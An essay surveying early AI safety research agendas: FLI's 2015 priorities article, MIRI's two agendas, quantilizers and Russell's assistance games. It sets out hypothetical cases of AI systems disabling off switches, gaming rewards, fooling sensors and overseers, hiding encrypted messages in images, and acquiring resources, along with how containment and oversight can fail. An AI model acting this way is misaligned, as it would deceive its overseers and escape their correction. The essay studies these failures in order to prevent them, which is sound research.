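In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a four-paragraph open letter and an attached article, both titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Thousands of people signed the letter. The article, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, contains the research questions. *AI Magazine* printed both at the end of the year, with the letter on page 3 and the article starting on page 105. The two are easy to confuse, but signing the letter doesn't show that someone intended to work on the article's questions.

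### What people signed

Most of the letter describes progress in AI research. It lists successes in speech recognition, image classification and translation, notes that even small improvements are now worth large sums of money, and suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty. Its one recommendation is more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence". It refers to what might go wrong only as "pitfalls", and it does not propose slowing AI development or passing laws.

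The letter describes the study of how to make AI beneficial as a significant expansion of AI research, which it says had until then mostly produced techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose. Signing it meant agreeing that this work belonged in the field. The letter ends by asserting that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today", and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made a similar claim about a year and a half later.

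### How the article is organised

The article grew out of a conference the institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and on law and ethics. The article covers many of the same topics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the first version and received comments from Dietterich and Horvitz, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and many others.

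The first half covers short-term questions, starting with economics. Russell and colleagues ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, how this will affect wages, and whether GDP will still be a useful measure. They also ask how people can live well without work, and suggest studying ancient aristocrats and the citizens of present-day Qatar. Under law and ethics, they discuss privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they write, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths rather than receive thanks for the lives saved.

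The article then turns to computer science, under the headings verification, validity, security and control. Its second half returns to the same four headings for systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that the chance of such systems need not be high to justify a modest research budget, just as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. They add that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This is a reply to critics who thought advanced AI very unlikely. It is less effective against Andrew Ng's objection that nobody yet knew how to work on the problem productively, because the insurance analogy assumes that research funded now would be useful.

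### The four technical headings

**Verification** means proving that a system meets a formal specification, which answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Russell and colleagues' example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers checked it mathematically against a specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Such a proof shows that a system's behaviour meets certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. The environment of seL4 is a computer whose workings the developers know, but a robot's designer knows only part of the robot's environment, so it may be more practical to prove that the robot acts correctly given the knowledge it has.

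Learning makes proof harder. The available theorems guarantee only that a trained program's error rate will probably be below some limit. In a simple textbook case, a program makes no mistakes on its n training examples. Its error rate on new examples from the same source is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

n ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here H is the number of programs that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.2 billion labelled examples. Russell and colleagues call the sample sizes prohibitive and point out that the theorems mostly cover somewhat unrealistic settings.

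**Validity** is the question "Did I build the right system?" A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ was a poor statement of what people wanted. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Suppose it earns a point per gram and the floor has 50 grams of dirt. Cleaning the floor earns 50 points, and each time the robot empties its container onto the floor and cleans up again, it earns another 50. A proof that the robot collects as much dirt as possible would be correct but useless, because the requirement should have been a clean floor. Amodei and colleagues' robot that makes messes to clean them up has the same fault. Russell and colleagues observe that no proof can rule out such faults, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

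**Security** concerns how to prevent unauthorised people from manipulating a system. In the short term this is mostly ordinary computer security, plus using machine learning to detect intruders and malicious software. In the long term the attack might come from the AI system itself. If validity and control remain unsolved, developers could run a system inside a "container" that limits what it can affect. A container that works for every system may be too hard to build, so Russell and colleagues suggest designing each system together with its container.

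**Control** concerns the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" One short-term topic is how a car should hand over to its driver, or more generally when a person should take charge, which was the problem in the Uber crash of 2018. The long-term topic is whether a system would let people switch it off. In an invented example, finishing a task is worth 10 points, and there is an even chance that the operator will stop the machine before it finishes. Leaving the off switch alone earns 5 points on average. If disabling the switch takes 2 points' worth of time, it earns 8, so training favours disabling it even though the objective function has no term for survival. Russell and colleagues use MIRI's word "corrigible" for systems that do not resist being shut down or changed.

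### What a doctoral student could have done with it

The article is more specific about some topics than others, so a doctoral student in machine learning who read it in January 2015 would have found some topics easier to start work on the following week.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what someone wants by observing what they do, would have been the easiest place for a student to start. The article cites algorithms that Russell and Andrew Ng published in 2000, and the student could have had one running on a small problem within days. Beyond that, the article suggests only in general terms trying different assumptions about how the observed person thinks.

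The off-switch problem would have been harder for the student to work on. The article recommends "experimental investigation of simple systems" that acquire goals such as avoiding shutdown, which is about as close as it comes to proposing an experiment. The student could have built the example above as a small grid world and confirmed that a trained agent disables the switch. The next step would be to remove the agent's incentive to do so, but the article does not define success for that step. It is not enough that the agent never resists shutdown, because a useless agent that switches itself off immediately would also pass that test.

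The student would have had the most trouble with a topic from the long-term part, how a system's grasp of "high-level human concepts" carries over to "radically new contexts". Russell and colleagues note that little work existed on this question and call for theory and experiments. The one paper they cite on it is by Tegmark, a physicist, and they do not name a concept, a dataset or a measure. Amodei and colleagues treat a related question under distributional shift and specify all three in their speech-recognition experiment. They also suggest trying the method on sentiment analysis and computer vision.

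The institute's longer companion for grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has more detail, though not all of it would help this student. In one section, the survey asks which software bugs would be most hazardous in a project to build superintelligence. It suggests getting programming languages to raise an error whenever a number becomes too large to store, which is a definite task but one for a software engineer.

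### Whether breadth was a weakness

The article devotes little space to accidents in machine learning. Its short-term section covers validity, including badly chosen objectives, in two paragraphs. The article has one sentence on systems that manipulate their own reward and nothing on safe exploration, compared with seven questions on autonomous weapons. It is still mainly about computer science, with economics, law and ethics taking up less than two of the eight pages of text in the January 2015 version. Much of the computer science concerns formal proof, security and the theory of rational agents, which most machine-learning students were not trained in.

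This breadth makes the article less useful as a guide to research. Despite its title, it does not rank its priorities, and Russell and colleagues repeatedly describe them as examples. An economist, a lawyer and a specialist in verification could each find a few relevant paragraphs, but no research community could take on the whole list. A later agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), describes many of its directions as approaches to the article's "broader priorities". This reflects well on the article's scope, but it also suggests that researchers had to find specific problems elsewhere.

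The argument for a broad agenda is that the institute first needed people to agree that AI safety was a legitimate subject. In *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, Conn (2015) recalls that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. Tegmark sought common ground between people who saw superintelligence as an existential threat and people who thought the press was treating AI unfairly. Bostrom signed, as did Dietterich and Horvitz, who doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible. The economists and lawyers would have had little reason to sign if the agenda had been a list of five machine-learning experiments.

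The article's wording also made agreement easier. It discusses superintelligence mostly through quotations, including one from a 2008–09 scholarly panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. The companion survey, by contrast, calls superintelligence "a very real possibility" and compares humanity's position beside it to that of chimpanzees beside humans.

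This defence works better for the letter than for the article. Conn was writing in the institute's own newsletter, and signing a letter that recommends research commits the signatory to very little. The letter also didn't settle whether safety research was legitimate. In the journal version of their agenda, Russell and colleagues added a reply, absent from the January version, to people who had called it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". Still, a researcher who wanted to work on safety in 2015 could now point to the heads of the field's main societies and laboratories, who had publicly agreed that it was worth doing. The researcher still lacked a well-defined problem in machine learning, and *Concrete Problems* supplied five.

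### From research priorities to public campaigns

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement also makes strong public support a condition. The institute lists 134,015 signatures for the statement and 11,251 for its 2015 open letter.

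The institute kept the press out of the Puerto Rico conference so that participants could speak freely, but it has since also addressed the general public. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation in the United States. The campaign cost $8 million, according to The National (2026), more than the $7 million the institute awarded in its first round of research grants. In one advertisement, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us".

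*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute organised the following month, warns of a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman signed both this and the 2015 letter, but the new signatories include political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Job losses were also the first topic in the priorities article, which treated them as a question for economists.

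Research remains part of the Future of Life Institute's work. *Our work* still lists grants to individuals and organisations, alongside policy advocacy, outreach and events. The institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade the leading AI companies. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies in six areas of safety and security.

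## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's two agendas

In December 2014, a few weeks before the open letter appeared, MIRI published its agent foundations agenda, a list of well-defined problems, hardly any of which belonged to machine learning. The agenda concerns the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making, and is meant to apply to smarter-than-human machines of any design. In July 2016 MIRI added the machine-learning agenda, for the scenario where such machines turn out to resemble existing systems. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between the two.

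### How MIRI chose its first problems

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, start from three requirements for a machine that is smarter than people. It has to pursue its goals reliably, the goals have to be good ones, and it has to cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Nobody had a working design for such a machine in 2014, so most of the engineering could not begin. They therefore kept to problems that met four criteria:

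- Tractable: researchers can make progress now, without knowing how the eventual machine will work.
- Uncrowded: few people are working on the problem, and ordinary AI research may not solve it. This ruled out program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein consider crucial to reliable software, because it already had an active research community.
- Focused: a solution would help people to align a powerful machine, and not only to build one.
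- Unsafe to delegate: AI systems may one day do much of the research in computer science. An automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor. But nobody could safely ask a machine that had reason to deceive its programmers to work out how to prevent deception.

Choosing uncrowded problems made the agenda harder for others to adopt, since a problem that nobody studies has no standard tests or researchers who already know the methods. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, included safe exploration and distributional shift, which already had large literatures.

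The problems may not have met the "focused" criterion. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people think decision theory and logical uncertainty sound like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help anyone build intelligent machines. They answer that developers could probably build a powerful machine without this theory, using methods that work for reasons nobody understands, but would then be unlikely to be able to align it.

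Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain the value of theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large for any computer to search, but the description defines the ideal that practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence.

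### World-models, decisions and smarter successors

The agent foundations agenda has six topics. One is how a machine should model a world that contains it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to the simpler ones. But this predictor is not part of the world it predicts, while a real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can alter. Nobody had an equivalent definition for that case. A similar problem arises if a machine's goal is to make diamond, which its designers defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine later adopts a quantum model of physics, it needs some way to find the diamonds in a model that may not represent atoms directly.

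For decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein use the example of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting always looks better, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. The program therefore defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1 point when it could have had 3. A better theory would recognize that the two choices must match. It would also have to cover a copy written in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

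Another topic is how a machine can trust a successor smarter than itself. The machine cannot check everything the successor would do, because if it could predict every decision, the successor would not be smarter. It needs a general argument, such as that the successor reasons the same way it does and that this reasoning is sound. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is an obstacle. A sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on formal proof cannot verify a successor that uses the same system. Soares and Fallenstein call this topic Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and report only partial solutions.

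### Logical uncertainty: a ball in a box

Suppose a box has one hole in the top and two at the bottom, left and right, with a very complicated contraption of ramps and levers inside. Someone drops in a ball and asks which hole it will come out of. A person who doesn't know which contraption is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory handles well.

Now suppose the person has a complete blueprint, B, and that a ball dropped into this contraption always comes out on the left, L. Since L follows logically from B, the rules of probability require

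P(L | B) = 1

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Someone who has the blueprint of a machine that sends a ball left or right would therefore have to know which way the ball will go, even if tracing its path through the blueprint would take a week. But someone who has only just received the blueprint might sensibly consider left and right equally likely. Soares and Fallenstein call such a person logically uncertain, because they have all the facts but have not worked out what follows from them.

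One approach is to treat both outcomes as possible, even though one is logically impossible, and to discard an outcome only when it leads to a contradiction. The person might start with a 50% probability that the ball comes out on the left, raise it to 90% after tracing the ball to a ramp that mostly feeds that side, and reach 100% at the end. It is hard to say which starting probabilities and revisions are reasonable. For mathematical statements, one group had defined starting probabilities with attractive properties, but other researchers had then proved that no computer could even approximate them.

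The problem matters for safety because a machine is in the same position whenever it predicts the results of a plan or of running a program. In 2016 MIRI's researchers found a method, logical induction, for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, lists it among MIRI's successes but adds that machine-learning researchers do not use it and were never meant to. MIRI developed it to make its own researchers less confused about what good reasoning is.

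### Correctable machines and learned values

The remaining two topics are closer to what most people would recognise as AI safety. One is corrigibility, which includes the off-switch problem from the priorities article. If a designer rewards the machine with 10 points for finishing the task and 12 for being shut down, the machine gains by getting someone to press the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed, roughly, making the two outcomes worth the same to the machine. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a partial solution, because a machine that gains nothing either way also has no reason to keep the switch working. They expect a penalty for deception to fail as well, because the machine could find ways to mislead people that the technical definition of deception doesn't cover.

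The other topic is value learning. A designer might label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering as bad. The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that anything human-shaped that looks happy is good, and a machine that learned this rule might build smiling mechanical dolls. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, since a machine can understand what its designers intended without adopting it as a goal, just as people know that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction but still use contraception.

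Soares and Fallenstein's agenda is more definite than the priorities article because it states fourteen technical problems under the six topics. None of the problems comes with a dataset to train on or a score to beat. A logician could have started work on several of them immediately, but a machine-learning researcher would have had to learn a different subject first.

### The assumption behind the machine-learning agenda

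In May 2016 MIRI asked what would follow if techniques similar to existing machine learning produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason roughly as generally as a person. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) states the new agenda's assumptions that future AI might be substantially similar to existing systems, that it might arrive within 20 years, and that researchers could usefully study machines that carry out limited tasks. Such a task might be to build a million houses or cure cancer, rather than to work out what humanity values and act on it.

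Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues. They imagined more powerful versions of existing systems and looked for what would go wrong. They rejected any method that works only because the system has not yet discovered some fact or strategy. They also wanted guarantees, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. An experiment on an existing system can show that a method fails, but it can't show that the method meets these requirements.

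### Three ways to keep people involved

Three of the agenda's eight areas would make a system safer by having it rely on people.

**Inductive ambiguity identification** means detecting when the training data are consistent with more than one answer. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network that the US Army trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to classify the photographs by brightness. A "Knows What It Knows" learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only when they all give the same answer. For a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, the "tank type" and "brightness" hypotheses would give different answers, so the learner would refer the photograph to a person. Under certain conditions, such a learner makes no serious errors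 and needs a person's answer only a limited number of times. But one of its hypotheses has to be correct, and efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, not for neural networks.

**Robust human imitation** means training a system to do what a trusted person would do. One method trains a second network to distinguish the system's answers from the person's, and trains the system to give answers that the second network can't distinguish. If the second network can judge grammar but not content, the system learns to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct. Imitation may also be inefficient, because imitating an engineer might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

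**Informed oversight** concerns a person judging work that may contain hidden faults. Suppose a system writes novels and a person scores them. The system could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Even a person much more intelligent than the system might miss this, because copying a book is easier than identifying the original. In a more extreme example, a system that draws pictures of cats hides encrypted messages in the least significant digits of the image. These digits would look random anyway, so an overseer without the key cannot effectively detect the messages.

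Paul Christiano suggested training the system to produce a report along with its work. For a novel, the report could list the books it draws on. As an invented example, suppose an original novel earns 6 points and a copied one earns 9, or 0 if the report names the source. The system then gains by copying and leaving out the source unless the penalty for the omission is more than 3 points, and the overseer can only penalize omissions it detects. Taylor and colleagues add that nobody knows what form the report should take. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and the system may misbehave in other ways that the designers never considered.

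### Goals, concepts and side effects

The other five areas are for systems that act without a person checking each step.

**Generalizable environmental goals** are goals about the world instead of about sensor readings. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must put a sandwich in a room, where a camera, a scale and a person with a button report on its success. The system could produce the same readings without a sandwich by showing the camera a photograph of one, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the person. Adding sensors would make the deception harder but not impossible. The researchers suggest the system could compare situations by what it would observe later, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. A system that fed itself a complete simulation would defeat this test too, so the comparison might also have to include the moments before the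 simulation began.

**Conservative concepts** exclude strange examples that technically qualify. Suppose a designer shows a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then tells it to make screwdrivers as cheaply as possible. A simple rule that separates the two groups may also accept a screwdriver a few millimetres long, which costs very little to make. The strictest rule accepts only the 10,000 originals, so the system cannot make any screwdrivers, since it cannot copy one perfectly. The designer wants a rule strict enough to exclude the tiny screwdriver but loose enough to allow new ordinary ones.

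Ordinary training does not make a classifier conservative in this sense. The classifier learns from typical objects, but a system looking for the cheapest object that passes will search among unusual ones, unlike those the classifier was trained on. A second network trained to reject anything that differs from the examples would be too strict, because it might reject a good screwdriver over a shade of paint that the system cannot reproduce. To compare the conservative approach with ambiguity identification, MIRI describes a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and notices the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks whether cats are food, while a conservative robot assumes that they are not. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative" had any natural mathematical definition.

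**Impact measures**, like the impact regularizer in *Concrete Problems*, penalise a system for changing the world. Taylor and colleagues are mainly concerned with changes that the operator wants. If a machine builds a house for a homeless family, the family's life will improve for years. A penalty that compares this outcome with the machine doing nothing counts the improvement as impact, so the machine can lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out.

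One proposal is to exempt any effect that results from the machine achieving its goal. If the machine builds a house for a family, the family's better life would carry no penalty because it results from the house existing, whereas stripping the neighbours' houses for timber would be penalized. But the rule would wrongly exempt a later collapse caused by bad design, which also results from the house existing, and would wrongly penalize spending money on materials. The machine would still have to ask its operator about some effects.

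**Averting instrumental incentives** means removing a system's reasons to gather resources, deceive its operators or prevent its own shutdown, whatever its goal. A machine that is uncertain about its goal, and believes that only its operators know it, may treat them with care. Taylor and colleagues point out that this protection fails if the machine becomes confident of the wrong goal. If it concluded that people value only the sensation of pleasure, it might acquire as many resources as possible to give everyone opiates. The researchers wanted a general method that would also remove incentives nobody had foreseen.

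### Mild optimisation and the quantilizer

The last area, **mild optimisation**, addresses the problem that a machine may go to extremes even when its goal is modest. A machine told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might use every available resource to check its count. Bostrom suggested that a machine could accept any plan that is good enough, a strategy called satisficing. But if the machine has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

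Taylor had proposed an alternative, the quantilizer, in 2015, before the machine-learning agenda existed. A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the probability that a careful person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that part.

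Write γ(a) for the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and c(a) for any harm it does that the score leaves out. The best fraction has a total probability of q. To pick from it, the quantilizer scales these probabilities up so that they add to 1, which multiplies each by 1/q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

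The sum is the expected cost of the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times that when q = 0.01.

In a hypothetical example, a person would choose with equal probability among 1,000 plans, scored 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000. The top plan gets its score through a loophole and does 1,000 points' worth of harm, while the others do none.

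| How the machine chooses | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan, like the person (q = 1) | 500.5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| From the best 10% (q = 0.1) | 950.5 | 1% | 10 |
| From the best 1% (q = 0.01) | 995.5 | 10% | 100 |
| Always the best plan | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

The 0.1-quantilizer gets most of the available score at a small fraction of the maximiser's hidden cost. Moving from the best 10% to the best 1% adds only 45 points of score but 90 points of cost. The harmful plan ranks first here, which is the worst case, so the quantilizers' costs exactly reach the bound. According to *When to use quantilization*, no strategy can achieve a higher expected score with the same limit on how much more likely it makes any action.

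The strength of the bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a person would cause a disaster in one choice out of 20, the bound for q = 0.1 allows a disaster in one choice out of two. The bound also limits the average harm, not the worst case, and the 0.1-quantilizer in the table still picks the harmful plan one time in 100.

The bound also doesn't guarantee that the machine will be useful. If only one in a million of a person's plans would cure cancer, a quantilizer can reliably find such a plan only if q is about one in a million, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm. Taylor and colleagues regard this as the main problem. The distribution has to be safe to sample from at random, but its best 1% also has to contain plans that are likely to work.

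The proof also assumes that the hidden effects are all harmful. Suppose a second plan, near the bottom of the ranking, brings 1,000 points of benefit that the score leaves out. The harm and the benefit then cancel, so the person's average net hidden harm is zero, and the limit of ten times that average is zero too. But the 0.1-quantilizer never picks the beneficial plan and sometimes picks the harmful one, so its average net hidden harm is 10. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

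Repeated choices weaken the bound further. With q = 0.1, a machine that makes three choices can make a particular sequence of actions 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as a person would, so the bound grows to a thousandfold if the harm depends on the whole sequence. MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes a later version for sequences of decisions. This version assumes that the costs are independent and is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimisation.

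The quantilizer is a simple idea with a short proof, and a researcher could have tested it on a game within weeks. Taylor and colleagues suggested a suitable experiment for mild optimisation, using Atari-like games with bugs that a clever player could exploit. A good method would score well without using the bugs. Although the quantilizer was ready to test, it "has received little attention from the AI safety field", according to *When to use quantilization*, which ranks it among the field's best innovations.

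### What became of the machine-learning agenda

In August, MIRI (2016) named five people who would work on the machine-learning agenda (Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire, Andrew Critch, Armstrong and Ryan Carey) and expected "modest progress" from them. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI graded its own progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the work on the new agenda fell under error tolerance, which got a 1 for 2016, and value specification, which got a 2. MIRI had predicted a 3 for both. Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction, from the older agenda, got a 5. The new programme was less than a year old, but Soares expected only a 1 in both error tolerance and value specification for 2017.

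According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the researchers on the agenda left the organisation "on good terms" for other projects during 2017. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than it had forecast. MIRI still considered the problems highly important and said it revisited them regularly, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. Tractability had been the first of its criteria for choosing problems in 2014.

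MIRI therefore reduced the programme without formally ending it, though little of it seems to have remained. The review grades MIRI's 2017 progress in three areas, all from a reorganised version of agent foundations. One area includes a paper by Carey on whether machines in Russell's framework would accept correction, so some related work continued under another name. The programme had a dedicated team for at most about a year and a half.

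The loss of the agenda's small team and the difficulty of its problems explain this better than a lack of money or a loss of faith in the agenda's main assumption. The demand for solutions that would still work on far more capable systems probably added to the difficulty. MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and spent just under $2.1 million. That year its staff also thought it more likely than before that AGI would arrive by 2035 and would share features with existing machine learning, which was the case the agenda was meant to address.

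Within a year of its publication, *Concrete Problems* had led MIRI to spend less time reaching out to AI researchers in general and more time collaborating with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

### From unpublished research to public advocacy

In 2017, MIRI began looking for an alternative to the way people train neural networks. Soares describes a search for new foundations for optimisation, designed from the start so that people could understand and align the resulting systems. MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, because it feared that some insights would help others build dangerous systems sooner. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they did not have to consider publication.

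Soares accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism. Secrecy also kept other researchers from citing, testing or extending most of MIRI's work, just as safety research was growing in the laboratories. Soares added that MIRI was not trying to persuade machine-learning researchers to take safety more seriously. Soares thought that outreach already made up most of the work inspired by concern about AGI, and that MIRI could contribute more by working directly on the central problems.

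Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the new programme had "largely failed" by December 2020. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. Research in the agent foundations tradition continued, and the same update highlights two theoretical projects that MIRI's researchers published that year.

MIRI then reversed its position on outreach. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. He said MIRI would continue some research but would probably give higher priority to policy and communications. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

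## Stuart Russell's value-alignment programme

Like MIRI, Russell worried about capable machines with the wrong goals, but he traced the problem to how his own field defined its subject, as building machines that pursue a given objective as well as they can. Students learned this definition from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which Russell co-wrote. In an essay for the website Edge, he complained that when such a machine does harm, researchers answer that its decisions were excellent and only the utility function (the formal statement of how good each outcome is) was wrong. He asked why that wasn't the AI system's fault, since people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

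### Why the definition had to change

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a mathematical reason for the concern. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 hours of factory work between production and maintenance, and its objective counts only the units produced this month. The best plan by that objective is 100 hours of production and no maintenance. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, so its owners may not be able to correct the objective later.

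Russell wanted to stop giving machines fixed objectives, rather than have designers write better ones. "Robot isn't given an objective!" he wrote on a slide for a talk that MIRI hosts. The robot would try to do whatever is best for a person by that person's own standards, and it would start out unsure what those standards were. Such a robot could learn that its owner values the vase in *Concrete Problems* by noticing that the owner always walks around it.

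This was also the founding aim of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*, Russell said that for designers to specify the values themselves "would probably be a disaster". In the Edge essay, he described the change as a move from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

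Russell expected this to be difficult because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ. But he pointed out that machines could learn from almost everything people have written or filmed, and that anyone selling household robots would have a financial reason to solve the problem. Critics have asked whose values the machines would adopt. Russell replied, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, that he knew of nobody in the field who planned to give machines a single universal set of values. A machine that learns what each person wants does not need such a set, although it still needs a way to act when people's wants conflict.

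### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Russell's programme started from inverse reinforcement learning, which he had worked on since 1998. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward function, whereas the inverse method searches for a reward function that would make a person's recorded behaviour the best choice.

Suppose each step across the room costs the owner 0.01 points, and the owner takes 12 steps to go around the vase when walking straight through it would take 10. If the owner is choosing the best route, breaking the vase must cost at least 0.02 points. The robot can work this out even though no designer mentioned vases. But the owner's route is equally consistent with a cost of 1 point or 1,000 points, so the robot needs more evidence or another assumption to settle on a figure.

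Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning alone. A robot that learned its owner's reward function and adopted it as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the owner's reward, so that it makes coffee for the owner. The method also assumes that the owner behaves as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently will not show the robot where the spare coffee is or explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

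"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) models value alignment as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The game begins with a randomly chosen goal, θ. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible goal is. At every step, both players see the state of the world and choose an action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot can therefore earn more reward by learning θ, and the person can earn more by revealing it. Nobody has to program teaching or asking questions as a separate objective. Alan Fern and colleagues had published a related model in 2014, but they treated the person as part of the environment, which leaves out the person's reason to teach.

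### Why an expert demonstration can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ ranges from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert, meaning someone who takes the best immediate action, makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable.

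| The person makes | Person's items are worth | The robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

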